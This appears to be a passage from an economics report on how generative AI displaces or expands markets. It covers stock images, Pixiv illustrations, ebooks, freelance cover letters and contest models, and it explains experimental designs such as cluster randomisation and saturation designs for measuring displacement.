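#### Stock images

In December 2022, the website Goldberg and Lam studied announced that it would accept AI-made images if sellers labelled them. It didn't allow them in searches for brands such as Starbucks or Tesla, because of copyright concerns. The researchers treated each of 1,841 search terms as a separate market and compared the 395 branded ones, where AI images were banned, with the rest.

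Starting about six months after the announcement, the markets open to AI had 119% more new images than they would otherwise have had, and 89% more artists contributed each month. But artists uploaded 20% fewer human-made images, and 22% fewer people contributed such images.

The researchers estimate that sales of new images rose by 48%, while sales of new human-made images fell by 32%. For every 100 images buyers would otherwise have bought, they bought about 148, with 68 human-made and 80 made with AI. Of the 80 AI images sold, about 32 replaced human-made ones and 48 were additional sales, so business stealing accounts for about 40% of AI image sales.

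That percentage depends heavily on an assumption about timing. The researchers could see whether an image had ever sold, but not when, so they assumed that it sold in the month the artist uploaded it. When they instead spread sales over the following months, based on how long a sample of images took to sell, the increase in total sales shrank to 13%, while human-made sales still fell by about a third. On these figures, about 72% of the AI images' sales replaced sales of human-made images.

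Even the 13% may overstate how much the market grew. The study counts sales of new images, so it could miss sales that older images lost to them. Customers buy a monthly subscription that includes a fixed number of images. If existing subscribers used more of their allowance, the number of images sold would rise without anyone paying more.

Some of the losses began before AI images arrived. In the first six months after the announcement, uploads of human-made images fell by 14% and their sales by 13%. Artists may have left because they expected the competition, or the two groups of markets may have been diverging for another reason. Artists who switched to branded images would also exaggerate the difference, but the results were similar with branded markets whose images were less like those in the markets open to AI.

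Buyers probably gained, because AI widened their choice of images. It didn't make images cheaper, since they all cost the same. The researchers used software to measure how much images differed from each other, and found that variety rose by about 6%. Variety among human-made images fell by about 4%, which is a loss to anyone who specifically wants those.

The researchers also trained a model on images from before the AI policy to predict which ones would sell, and used its predictions to measure quality. The average score for new images rose by 0.45 points from about 49, a very small improvement. It's more informative that people chose so many AI-made images when human-made ones cost the same, although the study doesn't put a dollar value on what they gained.

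The benefits were larger in niche markets. In markets with fewer than about 374 images before the policy, total sales rose by 63% and human-made sales fell by 23%. In larger markets, total sales rose by 35% and human-made sales fell by 38%. AI seems to have met more unmet demand in the small markets and replaced more existing sellers in the large ones.

#### Pictures on Pixiv

NovelAI, an AI image generator launched in October 2022, was unusually good at the style of art on Pixiv. By November, AI had produced 22% of new illustrations on the site but only 4% of comics, because it was poor at keeping a character looking the same from one panel to the next. Kim and colleagues used comic artists as the comparison group for illustrators.

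Illustrators who were on the site before the launch uploaded 10.1% fewer pictures than they would have otherwise. The drop was 14.3% among those who linked to places where they sold their work, and about 15% among the most productive 1%. The least productive half uploaded about 7% more. Fewer than 0.5% of the established illustrators switched mainly to AI, so most of the AI pictures came from newcomers. Illustrators who joined to post AI pictures uploaded about 15 a month, while established illustrators uploaded fewer than two.

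Human-made illustrations also received about 30% fewer bookmarks each. Bookmarks are free, but artists use the attention to attract paying subscribers and commissions. The study doesn't measure how much income they lost.

The researchers then checked whether artists lost more where they faced more competition from AI, which makes this study the closest of the four to the French one. Most pictures on Pixiv show characters from existing series, such as Pokémon. They measured the competition in each series by dividing the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. They also compared illustrators with comic artists who drew the same series, so a new game that made all Pokémon art more popular would not distort the result.

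Illustrations lost more bookmarks in series with more AI pictures. The estimates imply that bookmarks per illustration fell about 30% more in a series with 30 AI pictures for every 100 illustrations posted before the launch than in a series with none. Uploads fell about 4% more, but that difference could be due to chance.

These figures show that AI pictures competed with human-made ones, but not whether viewers were better or worse off. Many viewers evidently liked the AI pictures. Among illustrations no more than three months old, those that established artists made with AI averaged 63 bookmarks a month, compared with 75 for the rest. The researchers don't report whether the total number of bookmarks grew. Pixiv sells advertising and premium subscriptions, so it could profit if AI pictures brought in more visitors, even while the established artists lost attention.

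#### Books

Reimers and Waldfogel, whose study found that new releases had tripled, also estimate what AI books are worth to readers. In the May 2026 revision, they compare the value of all the ebooks released in a year with the value of the human-written ones alone, using each book's number of ratings to estimate how many people bought it. They found that AI books raised consumer surplus from new releases by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. The eventual gain in the earlier summary of their work was much larger, at 25% to 50%.

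The result depends on how many readers of an AI book would otherwise have chosen another new book. The researchers put this share at roughly 44%, using their model and an estimate from their earlier work on book sales. If the share were 25%, the gain in 2025 would be 9.8%, and if it were 75%, the gain would be 3.2%. Some of the remaining readers might otherwise have bought an older book, so the 7.2% gain measures a benefit to readers and not growth in total sales.

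Reimers and Waldfogel found no sign that AI had driven out established authors. People who were publishing before 2023 released more books from 2024 on, although some of these were written with AI. The number of human-written books held steady, and so did the number of ratings they received.

Chakrabarty and colleagues found signs of harm in a narrower part of the market. They ran AI-detection software on the full text of 14,419 novels, nearly all self-published, and matched the books to daily sales records. The software flagged more than a quarter of the text as AI-generated in about 20% of the books, which together earned 11.3% of the revenue. Early revenue per book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in six of eight genres. Among books with no detected AI text, it was lower in seven. The overall decline therefore can't be due only to poorly selling AI books lowering the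 average.

The exception was fantasy and horror, where revenue per book without AI text rose by 35%. AI text appeared latest and was least common in that genre, which the researchers take as evidence that AI caused the losses elsewhere. But fantasy may have become more popular, and one genre is not enough evidence to rule that out. Revenue per book could also have fallen because people were publishing more books of every kind.

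The same study reports that quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold in three years while the number of books that sold grew 19-fold. Neither figure shows how much the market grew, because the sample includes only books released since January 2023, so it starts almost empty and grows as new books are released.

Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that readers may have gained from lower prices and more choice, so the net effect is unclear. Their results could also be consistent with those of Reimers and Waldfogel, who studied every category of ebook and measured ratings and releases instead of revenue. A novelist could publish more books, get as many ratings for each and still earn less if competition has pushed prices down.

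## Contests in which everyone uses AI and the prize stays the same size

AI-made books and pictures take sales from human-made ones, but they also give buyers more choice. Some contests don't offer even that benefit, because the number of winners is fixed. If 200 people apply for one job, AI can improve every application, but only one person will get the job.

### Information that makes money but adds nothing

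Jack Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971) showed that information can be valuable to the person who has it but worthless to society. One of his examples was learning something shortly before everyone else does. Suppose a trader's AI reads a harvest report a second before anyone else and buys 1,000 tonnes of wheat at $200 a tonne, just before the price rises to $210. The trader's $10,000 gain comes entirely from the people who sold too early. If the AI cost $3,000, society is $3,000 worse off overall.

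Information can create value if it arrives early enough to affect what people produce. A forecast that reaches farmers before they plant can lead them to grow more of the crops that would otherwise be scarce, which benefits the people who eat them.

Other contests work the same way. A research funder with money for 20 grants will award 20 whether it receives 100 proposals or 300, but with 300 its reviewers have three times as much to read. If every shop uses AI to bid for the top advertising slot in a search result, one shop still gets it. The higher bids transfer money to the search engine, and the cost to society is what the shops spend on bidding tools. AI that helps a shop win a card-payment dispute or a policyholder win a disputed insurance claim moves money from the other side. But if the insurer was wrong to reject the claim, the policyholder also gets the protection they paid for,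 which is a real benefit.

### The arithmetic of a contest

Economists often use a simple model of such contests, named after Gordon Tullock:

Chance of winning = own effort ÷ everyone's total effort

Suppose ten equally good freelancers apply for a contract worth $1,000 to whoever gets it. Each puts in one unit of effort, so each has a 10% chance of winning. AI then makes an application count as two units of effort, at a cost of $20.

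| | Nobody uses AI | One person does | Five do | All ten do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance for each AI user | | 18.2% | 13.3% | 10% |
| Chance for each non-user | 10% | 9.1% | 6.7% | |
| Value of the contract minus the cost of AI | $1,000 | $980 | $900 | $800 |

The first person to use AI raises their expected winnings from $100 to $182, a gain of $62 after paying for the tool. The other nine lose about $9 each, or $82 in total, so the group is $20 worse off. Once all ten use AI, everyone again has a 10% chance of winning, but each has paid $20 for the tool. Nobody wants to be the only one to stop, because they would have one unit of effort against the others' 18, and their expected winnings would be $53, compared with $80 after costs if they kept using AI.

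AI can also make applying cheaper, which looks like a clear saving. But people may respond by applying harder. Suppose each unit of effort costs c, and each applicant keeps adding effort until one more unit costs as much as it adds to their expected winnings:

c = prize × others' effort ÷ (total effort)²

If n identical applicants each put in effort e, the others' effort is (n − 1) × e and the total is n × e. Each applicant therefore spends:

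c × e = prize × (n − 1) ÷ n²

With ten applicants and a $1,000 prize, each applicant spends $90, for a total of $900. The right-hand side doesn't include c, so if AI halves the cost of effort, everyone makes twice the effort and saves nothing. This result is extreme, and real applicants may stop before doubling their effort because they run out of suitable jobs or because a website limits how many applications they can send.

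The ten freelancers were equally good, so it didn't matter who won, but in real hiring it does. If applications help an employer find someone whose work is worth $2,000 more, they may justify $900 of effort. The effect of AI on hiring therefore depends largely on whether it helps employers choose better candidates.

### What cover letters used to show

Writing a cover letter for a particular job takes time. If good workers are more willing to spend that time, a tailored letter is what economists call a signal, because an employer can take the effort itself as a sign of a good worker.

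In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert studied these signals on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a brief letter. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score letters from 0 to 18, giving the most weight to how closely a letter addressed the job.

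Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, freelancers who spent longer on a letter got higher scores, and those with higher scores were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers seem to have known this, since a score one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250.

In April 2023, the website launched a tool that writes a tailored letter with one click. Only freelancers on the more expensive membership plans could use it, and employers couldn't see who had used it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) measures the tool's effects by comparing how results in web programming and internet marketing changed after the launch for 3,853 freelancers with access and 14,395 without.

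The tool worked as intended. Using it raised the keyword overlap between a letter and the job post by 1.31 standard deviations, and access to it helped people who had previously sent generic letters the most. Freelancers submitted more than three quarters of the AI-written letters within a minute of generating them.

The benefit to applicants is less certain. Access to the tool raised the chance that an employer would contact a freelancer by 5.2%, from about 7.4% to 7.8%. But this estimate assumes that freelancers with and without access would otherwise have followed the same trend, and the two groups were very different. Those with access had been applying for about 19 jobs per active week, compared with two for the others. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 a month earlier. Cui, Dias and Ye found that fairly small departures from the same-trend assumption could erase the effect, so they treat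 it as only suggestive.

### How the signal weakened

Cui, Dias and Ye found that after the tool became available, the link between tailoring a letter and being contacted by an employer weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and being offered the job disappeared. Employers who had hired on the site in the months before the launch reacted more strongly than those who hadn't.

The link between a careful letter and being contacted fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for other letters, some of which may have been written with ChatGPT. Still, people who kept writing careful letters by hand probably got less for the effort, because employers couldn't be sure who had written what. A comparison of people with and without the tool would not show this loss, since it falls on both groups.

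Galdin and Silbert found a similar decline over a longer period. By the spring and summer of 2024, a score one standard deviation higher was worth as much as a price cut of about $15, down from $26. High scores also no longer predicted that a freelancer would do the job well.

Employers turned to other information, including a freelancer's reputation score, which summarises past work on the site. The link between this score and being contacted became 22% stronger. This may have helped employers avoid bad choices, but it makes getting a first job harder for newcomers.

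Cui, Dias and Ye found no change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project, and no change in prices. So if the tool helped its users, it probably did so at other freelancers' expense. The data end five months after the launch, so the study could have missed slower effects.

Over the longer period, applications per job rose from 29 to 63, while the share of jobs that led to a hire fell by 3%. An application's chance of leading to a hire therefore fell by 55%. Most of the increase in applications per job came from more freelancers competing for fewer jobs, although AI may have drawn some of them in by making it easier to apply.

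Applications took about 1.1 minutes each on average, down from 1.5. Multiplying by the number of applications gives roughly 68 minutes of freelancers' time per job, up from 43. The comparison is rough because Galdin and Silbert couldn't time every application, but it suggests that faster applications didn't save freelancers time overall. Employers also had more to read, since they seem to have considered about 17 applications per job, up from 12.

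### Who gets hired without the signal

To estimate how losing the signal affects hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT. They then simulated the same market without letters, so employers could judge freelancers only by their prices and visible details such as reputation and country.

In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. One reason is that more able freelancers tend to have higher costs, perhaps because they have better uses for their time, so they can't match the lowest prices. Another is that the visible details explain only about 3% of the differences in ability.

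The total loss was much smaller, at 1% of the combined benefit to freelancers and employers. Average pay fell by 5%, and freelancers were 4% worse off, even after counting the time they saved by not writing letters. Employers got weaker workers but paid less, which left them better off by less than 1%. Much of what freelancers lost therefore went to employers as lower prices, and AI could greatly change who wins these jobs while barely changing the total value created.

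The simulation doesn't measure AI's actual effect, because it removes the letters completely, whereas employers in 2024 still gave them some weight. It also leaves out any improvement in the freelancers' work, and AI can help people write code. In the real data, the share of jobs completed fell by only about 1%. Either employers were still choosing fairly well, or AI was helping weaker freelancers get the work done.

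### When help with writing improves hiring

Better writing can also help employers see which applicants are good. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires*, ran an experiment with 480,948 people who joined an online labour market in June and July 2021. A random half got software that flagged errors and suggested clearer wording as they wrote their profile, which serves as a CV on the site. Unlike ChatGPT, the software couldn't write the profile for them.

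Among the 194,700 people who completed a profile and passed the site's checks, employers hired 3.34% of those with the software and 3.09% of those without it within a month, a relative difference of 8%. Those with the software didn't apply for more jobs or ask for more money, but the ones who found work earned 10% more per hour, probably because employers had picked different people.

If poor writing had helped employers spot bad workers, software that hid it should have left employers less satisfied with the people they hired. Employers privately rated workers who had the software 8.56 out of 10 on average and the others 8.63, a difference that could be chance. Wiles and colleagues conclude that clear writing helps employers recognise ability. The ratings are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because only about 7% of the hires in the software group would not have happened without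 the software. If employers had rated those workers one point lower than the rest, the group's average would have fallen by 0.07, about the difference the researchers found.

The experiment also doesn't show that total hiring rose. Wiles and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 paper that they couldn't test for crowding out, so the extra hires may have come at other applicants' expense. They expected the effect to be small because newcomers compete with many established freelancers, and thought it might even be welcome because newcomers struggle to get started. But an established freelancer who loses a job to a newcomer is still worse off. If the extra hires had instead all come at the expense of newcomers without the software, the software would have raised its users' chances of being hired by only about 4% and left total hiring unchanged.

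The two kinds of tool may also affect hiring differently. Software that corrects grammar makes an applicant's real experience easier to understand, while a tool that writes a tailored letter hides whether the applicant has read the job post. Galdin and Silbert found that, before ChatGPT, employers on Freelancer.com valued signs that someone had engaged with the job but put no detectable value on general qualities such as clear English. A grammar checker might therefore have left the most useful signal intact.

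Galdin and Silbert suggest that AI is more likely to improve matching when people write to inform rather than to persuade, for example when an employer describes a job. In an early test of this, employers with AI help posted more jobs but didn't make more hires (Wiles and Horton, 2025, as reported by Cui, Dias and Ye).

### Firms that compete for the same spending

A contest can also develop between firms that use AI to produce more. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model an industry in which customers' total spending depends on their incomes and not on how much the firms produce. Each firm's revenue is:

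Revenue = customers' total spending × firm's output ÷ industry's output

When total spending in a market is fixed, the contest formula applies with output in place of effort. Suppose buyers spend $1,000 in total on the output of ten firms that each make 100 units, so the price is $1. If one firm uses AI to make 120 units, its revenue rises to about $118. When the other nine do the same, the industry makes 1,200 units, the price falls to about 83 cents and each firm's revenue returns to $100. Each firm automates partly to win a larger share of the market, but if they all do it, their shares don't change.

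The "trap" in the title comes from a separate effect, in which layoffs reduce spending. Suppose a task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI. Workers who lose their jobs replace 30% of their wages from other sources, and they would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the industry's products. The industry therefore loses $35 in sales for each task automated. If there are seven firms, the one that automates saves $70 and loses only $5 in sales, while its rivals lose the other $30.

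The model also assumes that each further task is harder to automate. With one set of illustrative costs from the paper, and AI that produces no more than the workers it replaces, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, but their total profit would be highest if they all stopped at 35%.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas don't test this theory with data. It covers identical firms in one industry over one period, and in the basic version the owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. The layoffs wouldn't reduce spending if displaced workers quickly found jobs that paid as well, and firms would automate too little if the new jobs paid better. Allowing owners to spend some of their profits in the industry also narrows the gap between what firms do and what would be best for them together.

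Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas caution that their result about more productive AI concerns firms' incentives, and they don't claim that such AI makes society worse off on balance. Their measure of welfare adds up money incomes, so it leaves out the benefit of lower prices. The ten firms' customers, for example, get 20% more goods for the same $1,000. This differs from a contest for a job, where the losing applications are of little use to anyone.

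### Signs that a gain comes from a contest

The clearest sign is that the number of prizes doesn't change. To check, an analyst needs the number of hires, grants or paid claims across the whole market, which may not be fixed. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation of the market with cover letters, employers who didn't abandon their job posts made a hire 71% of the time, so better applications could in principle have led to more hires.

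Gains from a contest also shrink as more people adopt AI. This is easiest to see by comparing users' success rate with what it was before anyone had the tool, because comparing users with non-users can hide it. In the example of the ten freelancers, AI users are always twice as likely to win as non-users, even as each user's chance falls from 18% to 10%. Shrinking gains don't prove that there is a contest, though, since later adopters may have less use for AI, or competition may have passed the gains on to customers.

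Another warning sign is when entries increase but the winners are no better. Employers can measure how well new recruits perform and how long they stay, and research funders can track what their grants produce. If the winners are no better and people spend more time writing and reading applications, AI has made the process more wasteful. But if employers choose just as well and everyone spends less time on it, AI has created value even though nobody's chance of winning has improved.

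## Choosing a study design that can detect displacement

Random assignment makes two groups alike at the start of an experiment, but it doesn't stop one group from taking customers, jobs or prizes from the other afterward. This is called interference, and it made the AI marketing tool in the bakery example look better than it was.

### How interference misleads an experiment

Most experiments assume no interference, meaning that each unit's outcome depends only on whether that unit gets the treatment, not on who else does. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. It usually holds for headache pills, because my pill does nothing to your headache, but it usually fails for sellers who compete for the same customers.

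Suppose 100 sellers in a market each sell 10 units a week, and some of them start using AI:

| Sellers with AI | Sales per AI user | Sales per other seller | Total sales | Gain in an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 10 | 1,000 | |
| 5 | 11.1 | 9.96 | about 1,002 | 11% |
| 50 | 11.1 | 9.2 | 1,015 | 21% |
| 100 | 10.3 | | 1,030 | |

When every seller adopts AI, each one's sales rise from 10 to 10.3, a true gain of 3%. In an experiment that gives AI to a random half of the sellers, those with AI sell 11.1 and those without sell 9.2. The difference is 21%, seven times the true gain. The sellers with AI did gain 11%, but the rest of the difference comes from the other sellers' losses.

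Giving AI to only five sellers solves part of the problem, because they take so few sales from the other 95 that the control group sells almost as much as it would have anyway. The measured gain is then about 11%, which is the right figure for a seller deciding whether to be among the first to adopt. But that is nearly four times the gain from general adoption, so an experiment that treats only a few sellers can't be used to estimate the effect of giving everyone the tool.

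To state this more exactly, let Y(1, s) be the average sales of an AI user when a share s of sellers has AI, and let Y(0, s) be the average sales of a non-user. Three different effects then matter:

Gain in the experiment = Y(1, s) − Y(0, s)

Effect on non-users = Y(0, s) − Y(0, 0)

Effect of general adoption = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

With half the sellers using AI, these three effects come to 1.9, −0.8 and 0.3 units. Under SUTVA, the share s makes no difference, so the effect on non-users is zero and the other two effects are equal. Without that assumption, researchers need a market with no AI to measure the harm to non-users. To measure the effect of general adoption, they also need a market where every seller has AI.

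Interference can also make AI look less useful than it is. If non-users copy what users have learned, the control group improves and the measured gain shrinks.

### Randomising individuals

The simplest design is to give AI to randomly chosen workers, sellers or customers and compare them with the rest. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, did this for six months with 7,137 workers across several industries, half of whom got an AI tool built into software they already used. This is a good way to learn how AI changes one person's working day. But as with code review, any extra work that AI users create for colleagues in the control group makes the AI users look better by comparison.

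This design handles displacement badly in two ways. Losses within the control group inflate the estimate, as they did for the 100 sellers. Losses outside the experiment don't appear in it, as when a shop tests AI on half its own customers and can't see what its rivals lose. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), which covers experiments in online retail, acknowledges that it can't attribute the gains solely to a larger market.

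A retailer can at least check for displacement within its own business. If it records everything that both groups of customers buy over several months, it can see whether the extra sales replaced sales of other products or purchases that customers would have made later.

### Randomising whole teams or markets

Researchers can instead give AI to everyone in some markets and nobody in others, and compare total sales. If one seller takes ten sales from another in the same market, the gain and the loss cancel out. With the 100 sellers, researchers would compare 1,030 sales with 1,000 and find the correct 3% increase. The comparison would not show which sellers gained or lost, or whether any sales were taken from other markets.

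Randomising whole teams works the same way. It measures the extra reviewing that an AI user creates for teammates, but not work that moves to another department.

The design depends on finding groups whose members compete mainly with each other. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) describes a test of this on Airbnb. The researchers used past data to group similar listings, since those are the ones guests are most likely to choose between. They then ran two experiments at once, one randomising individual listings and the other randomising whole groups. By comparing the results, they estimated that 32.6% of the effect in the individual-listing experiment was due to interference. They consider this a minimum, which makes sense because some guests will still choose between homes in different groups.

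*AI Copilots in Real Estate* applies the idea to AI, using an experiment in Jinan, a Chinese city of about nine million people. A property platform there gave its agents an AI assistant, and the experiment then blocked it for agents in a random half of the city's neighbourhoods for about 11 months. Comparing neighbourhoods can account for sales that one agent wins from another in the same neighbourhood. But if the assistant leads a buyer to choose a flat in one neighbourhood over a flat in a blocked one nearby, the comparison counts that sale twice, as a gain in the first neighbourhood and a loss in the second. The data would also need to include other agencies' sales to show whether the platform had simply taken business from them.

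The assistant was introduced before AI chatbots were common, so the blocked agents had few substitutes for it. Keeping the control group away from AI would be much harder in a similar experiment today.

### Saturation designs

In a saturation design, researchers randomly assign each market a share of units to treat, such as 0%, 50% or 100%, and then randomly choose which units to treat. They can compare treated and untreated units in the same market, as in an ordinary experiment. They can also measure displacement directly by comparing untreated units in partly treated markets with units in markets where none were treated.

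#### Job counselling in France

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) used a saturation design to study young graduates in France who had been struggling to find work for at least six months. Private agencies offered some of them intensive help, including weekly meetings with a caseworker. The researchers sorted 235 local job markets into groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned each area a different share of eligible jobseekers to be offered help: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

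Eight months later, they surveyed 21,431 people. The main results cover the 11,806 who hadn't reported having a job at the start. A long-term job here means a permanent job or one with a contract of at least six months.

| People compared | Difference in the share with a long-term job | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Offered help, compared with others in the same areas | +2.5 points | 1.2 |
| Not offered help, compared with people in areas without the programme | −2.1 points | 1.3 |
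| Offered help, compared with people in areas without the programme | +0.3 points | 1.1 |

An ordinary experiment would have produced only the first row, and the programme would have looked like a success. The other two rows suggest that most of this gain came from jobs that other jobseekers missed out on. The evidence for their loss is weaker than the evidence for the gain, because its margin of error just includes zero. The loss was much clearer in areas of high unemployment after the 2008 recession began, where people who weren't offered help were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a long-term job. Elsewhere, the difference was less than one point.

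Only 43% of the unemployed people who were offered help accepted it, so the effect on those who took part was larger. Crépon and colleagues estimate that for every 1,000 participants, 36 found a long-term job because of the programme, but an estimated 48 of the about 2,300 other eligible jobseekers in the same areas missed out on one. That is a net loss of 12 jobs, though the researchers caution that the true figure could easily be zero. Still, comparing people within the same areas would have suggested a gain of 57.

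That difference changes whether the programme seems worth its cost. The programme cost €585 more per person than the usual service. The within-area comparison implies that €100,000 of extra spending produced almost ten jobs, but once displacement is included, it produced none.

The gains were also brief. After a year, people offered help were no more likely to have a long-term job than those who weren't. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty policies, concludes in its summary of the study that counselling helped people find work slightly faster but didn't improve their long-term prospects.

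An AI tool that writes job applications could easily produce the same pattern. The French results are a reason to test it in places with many vacancies and in places with few, because displacement may be small in the first and large in the second.

The study also shows that a saturation design can vary treatment less than it seems to. If counselling displaces other people, the harm should grow as more jobseekers get it, but Crépon and colleagues couldn't detect this increase. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young jobseekers on average, so raising the share of them offered counselling from 25% to 75% raised the share of all young jobseekers offered it by just 9.5 percentage points. An online marketplace would have the same problem if it varied AI use among its own sellers while most of their competitors sold elsewhere.

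The researchers also had no data on ineligible jobseekers, such as those with less education. If graduates took jobs from them, the total displacement was larger than the study found.

#### Business training in Kenya

A similar experiment in Kenya found that helping some traders didn't have to hurt the others. In *Growing Markets through Business Training for Female Entrepreneurs*, McKenzie and Puerto (2021) studied women who mostly sold everyday goods such as vegetables, grain and dried fish in small rural markets. Displacement seemed likely because many of them sold the same things to the same customers.

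The researchers randomly selected 93 of 157 markets and offered a five-day business course to about half of the women in the study there. The study then had 1,172 businesses offered training, 988 in the same markets that were not, and 1,377 in the 64 markets where nobody was offered training. Some of the women offered the course were later offered a mentor too, which made no clear difference to their sales.

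After three years, women offered training had weekly sales 18% higher and profits 15% higher than women in markets without training. The untrained women in the same markets as the trained women sold about as much as women in markets without training. Total weekly sales by the women in the study were about 14% higher in the markets with training.

Given McKenzie and Puerto's standard errors, the effect on untrained women's sales could plausibly be anything from an 11% loss to a 12% gain. Untrained women would have had to lose about 21% to cancel out the trained women's gains, so this comparison rules out complete displacement, but an 11% loss would still have cancelled half the gain. The market totals are better evidence of growth, although they are also imprecise, with a plausible range of roughly 2% to 26%.

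The extra sales could still have been taken from traders outside the original study. McKenzie and Puerto went back in 2017 to survey men who ran businesses in the same markets. The men's sales were slightly higher where women had been offered training, though the difference could be due to chance. The study leaves out traders who visit only on the weekly market day, so it could have missed losses among them.

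The women seem to have expanded their markets partly by selling new products, keeping regular hours and treating customers better. Trained women were nine percentage points more likely to have recently introduced a new product, and McKenzie and Puerto found no sign that they had cut prices to attract customers. Business owners also spent some of their extra income at each other's stalls. AI could have a similar effect if it helps a trader find something useful to sell that nobody nearby offers, but probably not if it only writes better adverts for the same goods.

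In some markets, this experiment offered training to about half the women in the study, and in the others it offered training to none, so it can't show what would happen if everyone were trained. None of the AI experiments described earlier varied the share of users across markets. A large online marketplace could vary it by treating each city or product category as a market, if few customers shop across them.

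### Switching a whole market on and off

A company that controls an AI tool can randomly choose which weeks to turn it on for everyone in a market and which weeks to turn it off. Comparing the two sets of weeks estimates the short-run effect of general adoption without requiring a second, similar market. Sales that sellers take from each other cancel out in the market's total.

The main weakness of alternating weeks with and without AI is that customers can move purchases from one week to another. Suppose a marketplace normally sells 1,000 units a week. In a week with AI, it sells 20 additional units and another 40 that customers would otherwise have bought the following week. If the company alternates weeks, it sells 1,060 units with AI and 960 without, a difference of about 10%. If AI were always on, each week would gain 40 sales from the next and lose 40 to the previous one, so the marketplace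 would sell 1,020 units a week, a gain of 2%.

Longer periods reduce this error. With four weeks on and four weeks off, the measured gain falls to about 4%. If the company also ignores the first week after each switch, it gets the correct 2%. This works only if people bring purchases forward by a week or less, but a customer who buys a sofa early might otherwise have bought it next year.

Some effects also continue after the company turns the tool off. The customer-support agents who had learned from their AI assistant stayed more productive when it broke down. If the "off" weeks benefit from what people learned in the "on" weeks, the comparison understates AI's effect.

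### Staggered rollouts

Companies often introduce AI gradually, which lets researchers compare people who already have it with those still waiting. If the company chooses the order at random, the rollout is an experiment. If it starts with the best teams or the most promising cities, the comparison has the same selection problems as any other study of early adopters.

Giving people a tool in random order doesn't prevent interference when those still waiting compete with those who have it. Suppose the 100 sellers get AI in stages. The measured gain is 11% when five of them have it and 21% when 50 do. AI users sell 11.1 units each at both stages, so the estimate grows only because the other sellers are losing more sales. A researcher might mistake this growth for sellers learning to use AI better. Once everyone has AI, their sales fall to 10.3 units each, and there is nobody left to compare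 them with.

Rolling out AI to whole cities at a time avoids this, as long as the cities don't compete with each other. Cities that haven't adopted AI yet make a better control group than cities that adopted it earlier, because the earlier adopters may still be gaining from it. Suppose AI raises a city's sales by 3% in the first year of use and another 2% in the second. If a city in its first year is compared with one in its second, the gain appears to be only 1%.

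Most rollouts also end too soon to show the long-run effect. A company that gives AI to its last city six months after its first has only six months in which any city can serve as a control.

### Bans, outages and regional launches

When an outside event changes who can use AI, researchers can compare the people affected with similar people elsewhere, without a planned experiment. As with the instrumental variables used in studies of AI adoption, this works only if the event affects the outcome solely by changing AI use.

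A national ban is useful for studying displacement because it affects competing firms in the country at the same time. If Italian firms lose access to AI together, sales that move between them cancel out in the national total, but sales that move to France don't. If France is the comparison country, those sales count twice, because they lower Italy's total and raise France's.

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban later that month. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied the ban's effect on more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared users in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban began and four after.

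Less experienced programmers in Italy became about 10% more likely to record any work on the site during the first two working days, and the quality of their work rose. Experienced programmers did slightly less routine work, such as fixing known problems, but their overall output didn't clearly change. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports no significant effect on the quantity or quality of work for all users combined.

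This is weak evidence about the value of AI, especially of today's models, which the study predates. Programmers could get around the ban with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, or use other AI tools such as GitHub Copilot. Kreitmeir and Raschky end their analysis after four days because of the Easter holiday, which is too soon for customers to have changed suppliers. Public activity on GitHub also doesn't measure sales, so the study couldn't have detected business stealing even over a longer period.

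The result also changed greatly between versions of the paper. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier version since replaced, reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% for two days. Because the two analyses of the same ban differ so much, neither is a firm basis for estimating AI's effect on an economy.

Outages are useful because their timing usually has nothing to do with how busy a firm is. But they tend to last hours, and people can postpone their work. If an AI tool fails for three hours and a programmer catches up that evening, hourly data will show a large loss and weekly data will show none. An outage may also affect every user at once, leaving only non-users as a control group, and they may differ from users in many other ways.

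Regional launches last longer, so rivals and customers have time to react. But companies choose where to launch, and if they start in countries where demand is growing quickly, those countries would have done better even without AI. A rule that applies to only some markets can allow a similar comparison, as the stock image website's ban on AI pictures in searches for brand names did.

### The price of better designs

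Randomising markets instead of individuals reduces the amount of independent information in a study. Sellers in the same town share the same weather, local employers and holidays, so 100 sellers in one town provide less evidence than 100 in different towns. The standard adjustment is:

Effective sample = number of units ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here, m is the number of units per market, and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between markets. Suppose a study has 10,000 sellers in 100 markets, and ρ is 0.05. The divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the study has about as much information as one with 1,680 independent sellers. Its margin of error is about 2.4 times as large as if the researchers had randomised individual sellers. Adding sellers to the same markets would barely reduce that margin, and it is expensive to add markets.

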